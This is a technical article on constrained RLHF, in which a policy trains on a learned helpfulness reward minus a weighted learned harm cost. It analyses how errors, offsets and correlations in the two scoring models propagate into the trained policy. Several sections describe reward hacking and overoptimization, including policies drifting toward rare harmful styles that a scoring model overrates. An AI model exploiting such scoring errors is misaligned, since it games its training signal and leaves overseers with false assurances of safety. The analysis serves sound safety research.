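# How Errors Propagate When a Policy Optimizes a Learned Reward Minus a Learned Cost

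## Training a policy on learned reward minus learned cost

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it when nobody can write the goal as a formula, because most people find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to define a good one. A scoring model learns to predict those judgments, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. One version uses two scoring models, one for how helpful an answer is and one for how harmful. Developers train the language model to raise the helpfulness score while keeping the average harm score below a limit. In practice, this means training it on the helpfulness score minus a weight times the harm score. Both scores are estimates and are sometimes wrong.

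### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which response each person prefers, and use these preferences to fit a reward model, a learned function that rates the quality of any response with a single number. Finally, the instruction-following model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The algorithm is often proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes small, bounded changes to the model. InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that established this procedure in 2022, used about 10,000 examples for the first step, comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the second and 31,000 prompts for the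 third.

The policy is the model being trained. It is a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x, and the model training starts from is the reference policy, π_ref.

The second step needs a bridge from choices to numbers. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r(x,y) and that the gap between two scores fixes the probability of a choice:

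P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. When two responses have equal scores, people choose each one half the time. They choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 3.

Developers can't observe the true score r, so they fit an estimate, r̂, by minimizing the average of −log σ(r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l)) over the recorded pairs, where y_w is the response that won the comparison and y_l is the one that lost. The estimate is usually itself a language model whose last layer outputs one number per response. Because the formula uses only differences between scores, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any prediction, so a reward of 5 has no meaning by itself. This is harmless when the policy only has to prefer some responses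 to others, but it is a problem when a score has to stay below a limit.

In the third step the policy trains on this objective:

maximize E[r̂(x,y)] − β E[D_KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))]

The averages run over prompts x from a training set and responses y from the policy. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's responses. It is zero when the policy is identical to the reference policy, and it grows large when the policy puts a lot of probability on text that the reference policy almost never produces. The KL coefficient β sets how many points of score are subtracted per unit of divergence, so a small β means strong optimization. Whether a given β counts as small depends on the spread of the scores.

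*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open language models, uses the penalty to stabilize training and to reduce reward hacking, in which responses earn high scores from the reward model but low ones from human raters.

### Why developers score harm separately

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a user who asks for help in becoming a serial killer. One response declines and mentions that such activities are illegal, while the other starts on an organized plan. The plan answers the request more completely and is better structured, so an annotator ranking helpfulness should pick it, while one ranking harmlessness should pick the refusal.

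If developers ask only which response is better overall, most annotators will presumably choose a refusal over a harmful plan, and the label won't show that the plan was more helpful. A reward model trained on such labels must then infer from the prompt alone whether a response was preferred for its helpfulness or its safety. *Llama 2* gives this as the likely reason that Meta's separate helpfulness and safety models each did best on their own test data. A single model would have to recognize adversarial prompts as well as rank responses. Annotators also have trouble judging both qualities at once. Dai and colleagues found that they agreed with one another more often when they judged each quality separately.

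The serial-killer request shows a conflict between objectives, because the same response is both helpful, in the narrow sense of doing what the user asked, and harmful. This conflict is a property of the response, so it would remain even if more data made both scores more accurate. Uncertainty, by contrast, shrinks as the scoring models improve. The two are easy to confuse because both make the right combined score seem hard to determine.

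For harm, developers fit a cost model ĉ, an estimate of a true cost c, with higher values for more harmful responses. The Bradley-Terry formula works as before, with the more harmful response of each pair as the winner. However, the formula doesn't fix a zero point, which a limit on cost needs. In the conference version of *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) note that ordinary preference models struggle to capture such a threshold. They therefore ask annotators to also label each response safe or unsafe, and add the term −log σ(ℓ·ĉ(x,y)) to the loss for each response, with ℓ = +1 for an unsafe response and ℓ = −1 for a safe one. This is equivalent to comparing each response with an imaginary borderline response whose cost is zero. A positive ĉ then means the response is probably harmful, and a negative ĉ means it is probably harmless.

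### The constrained problem and its Lagrangian

Ideally no response would ever have a cost above zero. Dai and colleagues start from that requirement and give it up, because reinforcement learning methods cannot easily guarantee anything about every possible response. They limit the average cost instead. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) states the resulting problem in what has become its usual form:

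maximize E[r̂(x,y)] − β E[D_KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))]

subject to E[ĉ(x,y)] ≤ τ

Developers choose the limit τ. Dai and colleagues set it to 0 in their first round of training and −3 in the next two, so that the average cost of later policies' responses had to be well within the harmless range.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to turn the constraint into a price. Take a number λ ≥ 0, the multiplier, and subtract λ times the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit:

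L(π, λ) = E[r̂] − β E[D_KL] − λ(E[ĉ] − τ)

This is the Lagrangian. Choosing the policy with the highest minimum value of L over λ is the same as solving the constrained problem. If a policy breaks the limit, E[ĉ] − τ is positive, so L decreases without bound as λ grows. If a policy respects the limit, L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the original objective.

Training reverses the order by holding λ fixed, finding the best policy for that λ, and then adjusting λ. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) proves that both orders lead to the same optimum, because the objective is concave in the policy. The proof assumes the policy can be any probability distribution. A real network has a finite set of weights and is trained with noisy gradient steps, so it may converge to a different policy.

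Collecting the terms of the Lagrangian shows what the policy trains on:

L(π, λ) = E[r̂(x,y) − λĉ(x,y)] − β E[D_KL] + λτ

For a fixed λ the last term is a constant, so training the policy is ordinary RLHF with the combined score r̂ − λĉ in place of r̂. Here λ is the number of points of reward that the policy must gain to make up for one extra point of cost. The limit τ affects the policy only through λ. The slope of L in λ is τ − E[ĉ], and λ is updated to lower L, so it rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls, though never below zero, when the average cost is below it. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes alternating between some policy training and a step in λ as the typical practical algorithm.

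### The best policy for a fixed multiplier

For a given λ and β, the optimal policy has an exact formula. Written out for one prompt, the objective is the average, over the policy's responses, of

r̂(x,y) − λĉ(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization of the average of

log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − (r̂(x,y) − λĉ(x,y))/β

Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference policy:

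π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r̂(x,y) − λĉ(x,y))/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition the quantity to minimize becomes D_KL(π ‖ π_λ) − log Z(x). The second part does not depend on π. The first is never negative and reaches zero only when π equals π_λ, so π_λ is the best policy. Lambert gives the full derivation for a single reward, and Liu and colleagues state the result for reward minus λ times cost.

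Z(x) involves every possible response and nobody can compute it for a real language model. It cancels, however, when one divides the probabilities of two responses:

π_λ(y₁|x)/π_λ(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] · exp(gap in combined score / β)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the reference policy answers the serial-killer request with the refusal half the time and the plan half the time. The refusal has reward 1 and cost −2, and the plan has reward 4 and cost 2. With λ = 1, the combined scores are 1 − (−2) = 3 for the refusal and 4 − 2 = 2 for the plan. With β = 1, their weights are 0.5·e³ ≈ 10.04 and 0.5·e² ≈ 3.69, so Z ≈ 13.74 and the plan's probability is 3.69/13.74, or about 27%.

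| λ | β | Combined score of refusal | Combined score of plan | Probability of plan | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 95% | 1.81 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 27% | −0.92 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 2 | 0.005% | −2.00 |

With no weight on cost, the policy almost always writes the plan. The third row solves the constrained problem for τ = 0. There the policy satisfies the constraint exactly but still writes the plan half the time, because the constraint limits only the average cost, and the negative cost of each refusal offsets the positive cost of each plan. A limit of −1 would reduce the plan's share to 25%, with λ at about 1.02. The last two rows have the same λ and the same one-point gap between the scores, but cutting β from 1 to 0.1 turns a mild preference for the higher-scoring response into near certainty.

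Implementations differ from the formula in small ways. Dai and colleagues divide the combined score by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier does not produce huge updates, and they split the KL coefficient β equally between the reward and the cost. The policy therefore trains on (r̂ − λĉ)/(1 + λ) with a KL coefficient of β/2, apart from an extra term that preserves its performance on ordinary instruction data. Relative to r̂ − λĉ, the effective KL coefficient is β(1 + λ)/2. With their β of 0.1, this is 0.1 when λ = 1 and 0.5 when λ = 9. Raising the multiplier in their system thus shifts weight from reward to cost and also penalizes movement away from the reference policy more heavily relative to r̂ − λĉ.

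### From hand-set rules to an adaptive weight

Separate scoring models are older than the constrained formulation. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) presents Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue agent that could search the web for evidence. One model predicted which response people would prefer, and another estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule. For reinforcement learning, the developers rescaled each score by its own running mean and standard deviation and added the two, so one standard deviation of preference counted as much as one of rule compliance. To choose among eight candidate answers at the time of use, they instead multiplied a squashed preference score by the geometric mean of the probabilities of following each rule.

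Sparrow also gave evidence that the two goals conflict. Training on the preference score alone made raters prefer the agent's answers much more often, but the agent also broke more rules when people tried to provoke it. Adding the rule score and adversarial prompts gave the lowest violation rate, and raters still clearly preferred the resulting agent to the baseline.

Meta trained Llama 2 on the safety model's score if the developers had tagged the prompt as likely to draw out unsafe responses, or if that score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness model's score. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses. An unsafe response that the threshold missed, on an untagged prompt, would have been rewarded according to its helpfulness score.

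Dai and colleagues objected that developers had to tune such combinations by hand for each use. In Safe RLHF, developers choose the limit, and training adjusts the multiplier λ according to a running average of the learned cost. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended this scheme in *Safe RLHF-V* to models that take images as well as text. They found that unrestricted updates of λ could make the model collapse, so they set an upper bound on λ.

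Liu and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a policy directly to preference pairs by inverting the closed-form solution to express the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities. For a chosen λ, they scored existing pairs of responses with a reward model and a cost model, drew new preference labels from the Bradley-Terry formula applied to r̂ − λĉ, and ran DPO on the relabeled pairs. Then they updated λ. On 2,000 test prompts with five responses each, plain DPO, which corresponds to λ = 0, reached an average reward of 6.16 and an average cost of 12.45. With λ = 0.4 the averages were 4.26 and −0.58, and with λ = 1 they were 2.90 and −9.47. Average cost fell as λ rose, as the theory predicts. At λ = 0.4 it was just below the limit of zero, but the standard deviation of the cost was 16.70, so many responses could still have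 been far on the harmful side. Learned models produced all of these figures, so they measure r̂ and ĉ rather than r and c.

Later variants tighten the constraint or move the trade-off to when the model generates text, as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* does with a frozen language model. The basic objective is still in use. In August 2026, *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* called it the standard constrained RLHF objective and tested a new algorithm on it by training a small language model against the reward and cost models that the Safe RLHF team released. Any errors in those two models carry over to every policy trained on them.

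### Two estimates and one maximization

The theory of constrained RLHF is mostly about the true reward r and cost c, but training uses the learned estimates r̂ and ĉ. In the paper by Liu and colleagues, r is the ground-truth reward that generates people's preferences, and the optimal policy is derived from r − λc, but the dataset is built with scores from pretrained reward and cost models. The closed-form policy is then optimal for the estimates, and how well it does on the true scores depends on where the estimates are wrong.

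In the serial-killer example, suppose the plan's true cost is 2 but the cost model outputs 1. With λ = 1, the plan's combined score rises from 2 to 3 and ties with the refusal's. The plan's probability then rises from 27% to 50% if β = 1, and from about 1 in 22,000 to 50% if β = 0.1. The one-point error in ĉ multiplies the plan's odds by exp(λ/β), which is about 2.7 when β = 1 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

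A real policy chooses among an enormous number of possible responses, and training makes those with a large r̂ − λĉ more likely. Some of these responses are helpful and harmless, while others have a large difference because the reward model scored them too high or the cost model scored them too low. The objective rewards both kinds equally. Even if the errors averaged to zero over the reference policy's responses, they would not average to zero over the responses that training favors. Lambert regards overoptimization, the stage at which the learned score keeps rising while true quality falls, as unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is a learned model. Here the policy maximizes the difference between two learned models, and the weight λ also depends on one of them.

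## Errors in the reward model and the cost model before optimization

Before the policy trains, the reward model is wrong by r̂ − r on each response, and the cost model by ĉ − c. These errors come from the people who label the data, too few comparisons, things the models can't represent, and responses unlike any in the training data. Safe RLHF is a useful case because Dai and colleagues reported both how they collected their labels and how often each model matched them.

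### Labels and the noise in them

Dai and colleagues worked with 70 annotators, chosen from about 200 candidates by a test that required at least 90% agreement with the researchers' own answers. For each prompt, the current policy wrote three to six different responses, which gives between 3 and 15 pairs. Annotators first labeled every response safe or unsafe by checking it against 14 categories of harm:

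- hate speech and offensive language
- discrimination and stereotypes
- violence and incitement
- financial crime, property crime and theft
- privacy violation
- drugs, weapons and banned substances
- non-violent unethical behavior
- sexually explicit content
- controversial topics and politics
- misinformation about ethics, law and safety
- terrorism and organized crime
- self-harm
- animal abuse
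- child abuse

A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. Annotators then ranked the responses in each pair twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. An insult and instructions for a terrorist attack get the same "unsafe" label, so only the harmlessness rankings show severity.

Annotators agreed with one another on 69.00% of helpfulness judgments and 66.53% of safety judgments, where random choices between two options would give 50%. This disagreement limits how accurately any model can predict the labels. If annotators judge a pair independently and a fraction p of them prefer the first response, two annotators agree with probability p² + (1−p)². A perfect model always predicts the majority choice, so it matches a single annotator with probability p or 1−p, whichever is larger. If all pairs were equally difficult, 69.00% agreement would limit the reward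 model to 81% accuracy. If some pairs were obvious and annotators guessed on the others, the maximum could be as low as 69%. The same calculation for safety gives a maximum accuracy between 67% and 79%.

| Test accuracy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, ranking pairs | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% |
| Cost model, ranking pairs | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% |
| Cost model, safe or unsafe | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |

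All the ranking accuracies lie within these ranges. If the test labels were as noisy as the agreement figures imply, much of the shortfall from 100% comes from disagreement among annotators, which better training would not remove. A model that reached the highest accuracy these labels allow would still repeat any mistake that most annotators make.

After the first round, the cost model's accuracy at classifying responses as safe or unsafe fell by 11 percentage points, and its error rate rose from about one in 23 responses to one in six. By then, Dai and colleagues had added prompts from red-teaming, in which researchers try to provoke harmful responses, and the policy was writing fewer harmful responses to the original prompts. Either change could have made the classification harder. The accuracy figures also count harmful responses with a negative cost together with harmless responses with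 a positive cost, but only the first kind of error makes a policy look safer than it is.

Random labeling mistakes also shrink the differences between scores. Suppose the true cost gap between a plan and a refusal is 3, so that careful annotators would label the plan more harmful 95% of the time, but a random fifth of the labels are reversed. The plan is then labeled more harmful only 77% of the time, and the cost model fits a gap of 1.22. If the true gap were 6, the fitted gap would still be only 1.38. No fitted gap could exceed log 4, or about 1.39, because at most 80% of the labels can favor the same response. These mistakes therefore compress large differences the most, and an extremely harmful response may get a cost only slightly above that of a moderately harmful one.

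Annotators also differ in what they value and how carefully they work. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, describe a common extension of the Bradley-Terry model that multiplies the score gap by a number representing each annotator's reliability. They warn that ignoring such differences can bias the scores. Collecting more labels from the same mixture of people would estimate their blended opinion more precisely, but it wouldn't settle whose opinion the score should represent.

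### Limited data, missing features and unfamiliar responses

The learned reward and cost would contain some error even with perfect annotators, because annotators can compare only a finite number of pairs. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, bound this error for scores that are weighted sums of d known features. Leaving out constants, the bound shrinks like √(d/N) for N comparisons, so halving it takes four times as much data. The bound is larger for responses with features that rarely differed between the two responses in a pair. For example, if annotators never compared a polite and a rude version of the same harmful instructions, their choices provide little evidence of how politeness should affect the cost.

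Comparisons with a nearly certain outcome are also less informative. The information in a comparison is proportional to σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), where z is the score gap. That product is 0.25 when the gap is zero and 0.045 when it is 3. Comparing a refusal with a detailed criminal plan therefore shows that the plan is more harmful, but gives little information about how much more.

Latham and Moharrami note that when a model can't represent what the annotators are judging, the resulting error need not vanish as the number of comparisons grows. They also note that their bound doesn't automatically apply to neural reward models. The models in Safe RLHF, for example, score a single question and answer, so they can't detect a harmful project that a user divides into several innocent-looking requests.

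A model may also learn a feature that usually accompanies harmlessness instead of harmlessness itself. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on Anthropic's public comparison data for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. In a test that paired an answer with a refusal, the harmlessness-only models preferred the refusal 99% of the time when refusing was correct, but preferred the answer only 6% of the time when answering was correct. Neither response to a harmless request is harmful, so an accurate cost model would score them about equally. These models seem to have learned that refusals are harmless and that most other responses are not.

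The last source of error is change in the policy. Both models learn from an earlier policy's responses, then score responses from a policy that increasingly differs from it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a toy experiment in which a "response" is a point in a square and the reward model is a very small neural network. The reward model ranked pairs accurately under the starting policy, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy changed, and the true reward rose at first and then declined. Retraining the reward model with more weight on responses that the current policy was more likely to produce restored its accuracy around those responses, and three such iterations produced a policy close to the best possible one. Safe RLHF's three rounds have a similar effect, because each round starts by collecting labels on new responses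 from the latest policy. Within a round, however, the reward and cost models stay fixed while the policy changes.

### The offset and scale of the cost

Comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so they can't reveal an offset b(x), a number added to the score of every response to prompt x. An offset in the reward doesn't change the policy, because it multiplies the weight of every response to the prompt and the normalizing sum Z(x) by the same factor, exp(b(x)/β).

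An offset in the cost also cancels out of the policy as long as λ is fixed. But λ depends on the constraint, and replacing ĉ with ĉ + b(x) turns the requirement E[ĉ] ≤ τ into

E[ĉ(x,y)] ≤ τ − E[b(x)]

An offset that averages +1 is therefore equivalent to lowering the limit by 1. In the serial-killer example, the refusal has a cost of −2 and the plan a cost of 2. With β = 1 and τ = 0, adding the same offset to both costs gives these results:

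| Offset | Equivalent limit on the original costs | λ | Probability of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 1.02 | 25% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 50% |
| −1 | 1 | 0.48 | 75% |
| −2 | 2 | 0 | 95% |

All four cost models rank responses by harmfulness identically, so no test of ranking accuracy could distinguish them. With an offset of −2, the constraint has no effect and the policy optimizes only the reward.

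Offsets that differ between prompts matter only through their average. If half the prompts have an offset of +5 and half have −5, λ doesn't change. If developers altered the mix of prompts, as Dai and colleagues did between rounds, the offsets would no longer cancel and λ would change.

The scale of the cost is less arbitrary than its offset, because the formula maps a gap of 1 to a 73% chance of being chosen. But noisy labels and regularization both shrink the gaps. For example, in their second and third rounds, Dai and colleagues added a small penalty on the squared scores, which pulls the scores toward zero. Two cost models can therefore rank every pair identically and still have different scales.

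Multiplying every cost by a positive number k turns the constraint into E[ĉ] ≤ τ/k. When τ is zero, the constraint doesn't change. The multiplier goes from λ to λ/k, so the product of multiplier and cost stays the same, and so does the policy. When τ isn't zero, the limit changes. With τ = −1 in the example, doubling the costs relaxes the limit to −0.5 and raises the plan's probability from 25% to 37.5%. Halving the costs tightens the limit to −2, which is the cost of the refusal, so the policy would have to stop writing the plan entirely, and no finite λ can make it do that.

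The scale of the cost model's outputs mattered in Safe RLHF's last two rounds, where the cost limit was −3. It probably had some effect in the first round too, even though the limit was zero, because the effective KL coefficient depends on the multiplier λ. A smaller λ therefore doesn't fully compensate for larger costs.

### What anchors zero

The safe/unsafe term in Safe RLHF's cost loss constrains the offset. Adding a constant to every cost leaves the comparison part of the loss unchanged, but it lowers the loss on unsafe responses and raises it on safe ones. Setting the derivative with respect to this constant to zero shows that, without the penalty on squared scores, the average of σ(ĉ) over the labeled responses must equal the fraction that annotators labeled unsafe. A cost of zero then corresponds roughly to a response that annotators would call unsafe half the time, and a cost of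 −3 to one they would call unsafe about 5% of the time.

This anchor is only as accurate as the labels. If annotators miss some harmful responses, all costs shift downward and the constraint loosens. The balance also holds only on average over the training data, so the zero point can be too high for some kinds of prompts and too low for others.

Labels alone are not enough either. When Dai and colleagues used the output of a safe/unsafe classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less than it did with their combined loss. They attribute the difference to the rankings, which give the policy a direction to improve in, whereas the algorithm uses the labels to determine when to adjust λ.

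HC-RLHF, which adds a statistical safety test to constrained training, drops the safe/unsafe term from the cost model's loss. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) argue that the term artificially inflates the costs of harmful responses and deflates those of harmless ones. They fit the cost model to comparisons alone, but still require the average cost to stay below an absolute limit. The comparisons don't tie a cost of zero to the border between safe and unsafe. Where zero falls depends instead on details such as the last layer's initialization, so two cost models that predict identical preferences could put the same policy on opposite sides of the limit. Other recent work keeps the safe/unsafe labels; for instance, *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) trains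 its cost model with the Safe RLHF loss.

Latham and Moharrami point to another solution, which is to set the limit relative to the reference policy. In terms of cost, the requirement becomes

E_π[ĉ] − E_π_ref[ĉ] ≤ −Δ

where Δ is the required improvement. Any offset appears in both averages and cancels. The scale still matters unless Δ is zero, and the requirement has a different meaning. A policy can be much less harmful than a very harmful reference policy and still be unacceptable.

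### Why the two errors are probably correlated

In Safe RLHF, the same annotators ranked the same pairs for both the reward model and the cost model. Both models started from LLaMA-7B, an open language model from Meta, and were trained with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data. Their errors are therefore unlikely to be independent, and errors in r̂ and ĉ can cancel or add up in r̂ − λĉ.

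Because the two models are trained on the same pairs, they have the same gaps in their data. Both are likely to be unreliable on a language or writing style that the pairs don't include, though not necessarily in the same direction. Annotators can introduce errors with a definite direction. Dai and colleagues found in early consultations that annotators might struggle to separate helpfulness from harmlessness, and wrote guidelines to help them. An annotator who wrongly considers a response harmful may also rank it as less helpful, which pushes ĉ up and r̂ down. An annotator impressed by a long list of steps that wouldn't work may rate the response as both more helpful and more harmful, which pushes both scores up.

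*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) provides some indirect evidence about the effect of a shared base model. It reports that when two language models both answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they are more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they share a developer or base architecture. The evidence is indirect because those models answer the same question, whereas reward and cost models predict different things.

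Tanwar and Atanasova compared separately trained helpfulness and harmlessness models with the same base. They identified the 10% of neurons most active on each objective's data. About 50% of the neurons in the two sets combined belonged to both, compared with 30% for random sets with the same distribution across layers. In a model trained on both objectives, disabling the shared neurons reduced accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests, while disabling the neurons specific to one objective reduced it by at most 1.2 points. But copying the shared neurons' activations from the single-objective models into this model tended to move its harmlessness results in opposite directions, depending on which model they came from. Models with the same base thus share neurons in which errors could arise together, but sharing a base doesn't determine whether those errors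 have the same sign.

Correlation between the two models' scores is much better documented than correlation between their errors. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic researchers found that models trained only on helpfulness data did far worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, strong models that rank high on helpfulness tend to rank lower on harmlessness. *RMB* attributes this partly to helpfulness favoring detailed answers and harmlessness favoring refusals. This pattern mostly reflects a conflict between the objectives rather than correlated errors.

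No one seems to have published a direct measurement of the correlation between r̂ − r and ĉ − c. Measuring it would require the true values of r and c for the same responses. Researchers could approximate these values with two gold models, which are larger models that stand in for human judgment. Before computing the correlation, they would have to subtract each prompt's average error so that arbitrary offsets didn't affect the result.

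Training the reward model and the cost model from different base models might reduce any correlation between their errors, but it could also make the policy worse. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), policies trained with PPO performed significantly worse when the reward model and the policy started from different base models. Even reward models with top benchmark scores often failed to improve the policy in that case. Developers who follow this evidence would start both the reward model and the cost model from the policy's base model.

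### Why good test accuracy doesn't guarantee a good policy

A test set measures errors only on the responses it contains, but optimization favors the responses with the highest scores. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) formalize this problem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measure a policy's regret, its shortfall in true reward compared with the best policy, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies. They call a training distribution safe if every reward model with a low average error on it leads to a policy with low regret. A distribution that covers every possible response can be safe, but the average error must be below a bound proportional to the probability of the rarest response. For a language model, that probability is so small that the bound is useless in practice.

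Their example is a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Harmful answers can come in many styles, and some styles, such as using a cat emoji in place of every space, are almost absent from the training data. A reward model can overrate harmful answers in that style without noticeably raising its average error. They prove that a KL penalty doesn't rule out the problem if, for every prompt, the reference policy gives some bad response a low enough probability.

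An error that is tiny on average under the reference policy can greatly change the closed-form policy. Suppose the reference policy produces a particular harmful response once in a million samples, and all other responses have equal combined scores. With β = 0.1, an error of 1.38 points in that response's favor multiplies its odds by about a million, so the optimized policy produces it about half the time. The same error adds only about 0.0000014 points to the average error under the reference policy. When λ = 1, the effect is the same whether the reward model scored the response 1.38 points too high or the cost model scored it 1.38 points too low.

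Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that this is a worst-case result. Under their definition, a single bad reward model makes a distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that model. They say it is still unclear how much of the error seen in practice comes from such failures.

The result also assumes that training finds the optimal policy. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) find that with policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, errors on responses with a very low starting probability barely affect training. This is because each response influences the update in proportion to its current probability. A policy that wrote 31,000 responses would have about a 3% chance of producing the one-in-a-million response, so the error would probably never affect training. Longer training weakens this protection, because the starting probability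 that counts as negligible shrinks exponentially with training time. The proof also covers only a simplified policy responding to a single prompt. A real policy could still reach a rare style gradually if the responses along the way also scored well.

Shang and colleagues also show that some errors help. Scoring a mediocre but common response too low can keep the policy from settling on it before finding a better one. Ranking accuracy gives this error the same weight as one that scores the worst response highest.

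Experiments suggest that a reward model's accuracy helps predict how well a policy optimized against it will perform, but isn't enough to predict it reliably. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different fractions of the labels reversed. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and optimized policies against the other nine. The rank correlation between a model's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance was 0.75 when the policy chose the best of several sampled responses and 0.61 when it was trained with PPO. Models with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different policies. All ten models had the same base, so the experiment couldn't test what happens when the true reward depends on something that this base represents poorly.

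In *RewardBench 2*, PPO gave worse results with poor reward models than with decent ones. But the results were about equally good for all reward models with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5, provided that the reward model's base model and training prompts matched the policy's. Neither study trained a policy on reward minus cost, so neither tested how accurate a cost model must be to enforce a limit.

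Safe RLHF trained a policy with imperfect reward and cost models, and they were good enough for a large improvement. Over three rounds, with cost models that ranked about 75% of pairs correctly, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human annotators, not the cost model, judged which responses were harmful. But they worked for the same project as the people who labeled the training data, so the result wouldn't reveal harms that the annotators tended to overlook.

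## How the two errors combine in the difference

The policy trains on a difference between two scores, so the error that matters is the error in the difference. Let a be the reward model's error on a response and b the cost model's error, so that r̂ = r + a and ĉ = c + b. Then

r̂ − λĉ = (r − λc) + (a − λb)

The first bracket is the true combined score, and the second is the combined error. A positive a or a negative b raises a response's combined score.

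### The size of the combined error

Consider all the responses that the reference policy might write to one prompt, and subtract from a and b their averages over those responses. This removes any offset in the scores and doesn't change any comparison between responses. Squaring the combined error gives a² + λ²b² − 2λab, and averaging over the responses gives its variance:

Var(a − λb) = Var(a) + λ²Var(b) − 2λCov(a,b)

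The reward model's error adds a fixed amount to the error variance of the combined score, while the cost model's error adds an amount that grows with the square of the multiplier λ. If the two models are equally noisy and their errors are uncorrelated, the cost model accounts for half of the error variance at λ = 1, 80% at λ = 2 and 99% at λ = 10. When λ is large, the combined score is about as reliable as the cost model alone, because the true cost term λc grows as fast as the error term λb. Dividing by 1 + λ, as Dai and colleagues do, doesn't change the score's reliability, because it shrinks the true score and the error equally.

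The last term depends on whether the two errors move together. If both scores are too high, the subtraction cancels part of the mistake. If a response instead looks more helpful and less harmful than it is, both mistakes raise the combined score. This table gives the standard deviation of the combined error when a and b each have a standard deviation of 1:

| λ | Correlation −0.5 | Correlation 0 | Correlation +0.5 |
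|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.32 | 1.12 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.65 | 2.24 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 5.57 | 5.10 | 4.58 |

If the reward and cost errors have a correlation of +0.5 and the multiplier λ is small, the difference is more accurate than the reward score alone. At λ = 5, most of the error comes from the cost score, and the correlation has much less effect. Shared annotators and a shared base model make some correlation likely, but its sign is unknown.

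Latham and Moharrami give a worst-case bound that needs no assumption about the correlation. If the reward error is at most ε_r and the cost error is at most ε_c, then for a given λ the errors change the best achievable value of the Lagrangian by at most ε_r + λε_c. The errors add directly instead of in squares, which also happens in the variance formula when the correlation is −1. With unit standard deviations and λ = 2, the combined error then has a standard deviation of 1 + 2 = 3, compared with 2.24 for uncorrelated errors.

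### Why contested prompts suffer most

Subtracting the cost from the reward can cancel most of the true scores but not their errors. Suppose a response is truly 6.0 points more helpful than a refusal, and its weighted cost, λc, is truly 5.5 points higher. The estimate of each gap has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The response's true advantage is 0.5 points, but the error in its estimate has a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71. The standard deviation of the error is therefore about 8% of the true value for the reward gap, 9% for the weighted cost gap and 141% for the difference between them.

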